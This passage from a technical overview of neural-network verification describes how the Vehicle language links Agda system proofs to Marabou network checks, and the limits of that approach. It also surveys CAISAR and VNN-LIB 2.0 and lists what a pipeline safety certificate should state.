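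*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) splits the proof for a whole system into three parts. The first shows that the surrounding program is safe if the network meets a requirement in real-world units. The second shows that a requirement on the scaled numbers implies the one in real-world units. The third shows that the actual network meets the scaled requirement. General proof assistants can handle the program but not large networks, while network verifiers can handle large networks but not the program. Neither is well suited to the conversion between real-world units and scaled numbers.

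Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A small network steers it using the current and previous readings, x and y, from a position sensor that can be off by 0.25 metres. With the proof assistant Agda, they proved that the car never leaves the road if the network's output c meets this condition:

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres.

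The network's inputs are scaled so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The user writes the condition in metres along with the scaling formula, and the Vehicle language translates them into two queries for Marabou. Once Marabou has proved the property, Agda can use it in the proof about the car. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

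Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translation into Marabou queries preserves the meaning of the requirement, but they have not proved this for the export to Agda. Vehicle accepts only linear conditions. For the camera, it would reject "1440 divided by the width is at least 32", so an engineer would have to rewrite this as "the right edge minus the left edge is at most 0.045". Vehicle also assumes exact arithmetic, so it wouldn't detect the rounding error that made the car brake.

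CAISAR, the other language for such requirements, works with many more verifiers but doesn't connect the network's proof to one about the larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues list five things that verification needs from programming languages:

- a precise meaning for every specification
- a way across the embedding gap
- proofs that apply to the code that runs
- proofs that a separate program can check
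- a way to train networks towards the same specification that the verifier checks

No tool they examined offers all five. By their count Vehicle offers three, and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, offers none. Ideally, they would have a single language for training, specification and proof, but they consider it more realistic for now to connect existing tools through precisely specified interfaces.

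Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), fills some of these gaps. It has a precisely defined meaning and lets one specification refer to several networks, or to the same network twice. An engineer can therefore limit the difference between a network's outputs for two inputs without fixing either input in advance. Each specification must also declare its type of number. If that type is "real", the verifier is explicitly allowed to ignore rounding, but its result may then be wrong for the deployed network. ONNX, the file format that usually holds the network itself, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

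### What a pipeline certificate should state

A reader should be able to find these facts in any certificate for a pipeline:

- The input set: which images the certificate covers, which changes it allows, and how it measures them.
- The preprocessing: how the program crops, resizes and scales the image, and whether the allowed changes apply before or after this.
- The steps covered: where the verified function starts and ends, and what the proof assumes about other inputs, such as a radar reading or a stored velocity.
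- The arithmetic: exact numbers or a particular floating-point format, together with the versions of the network file and the software that runs it.
- The type of guarantee: whether it holds for every allowed change or only for a stated share of random ones, and with what confidence.
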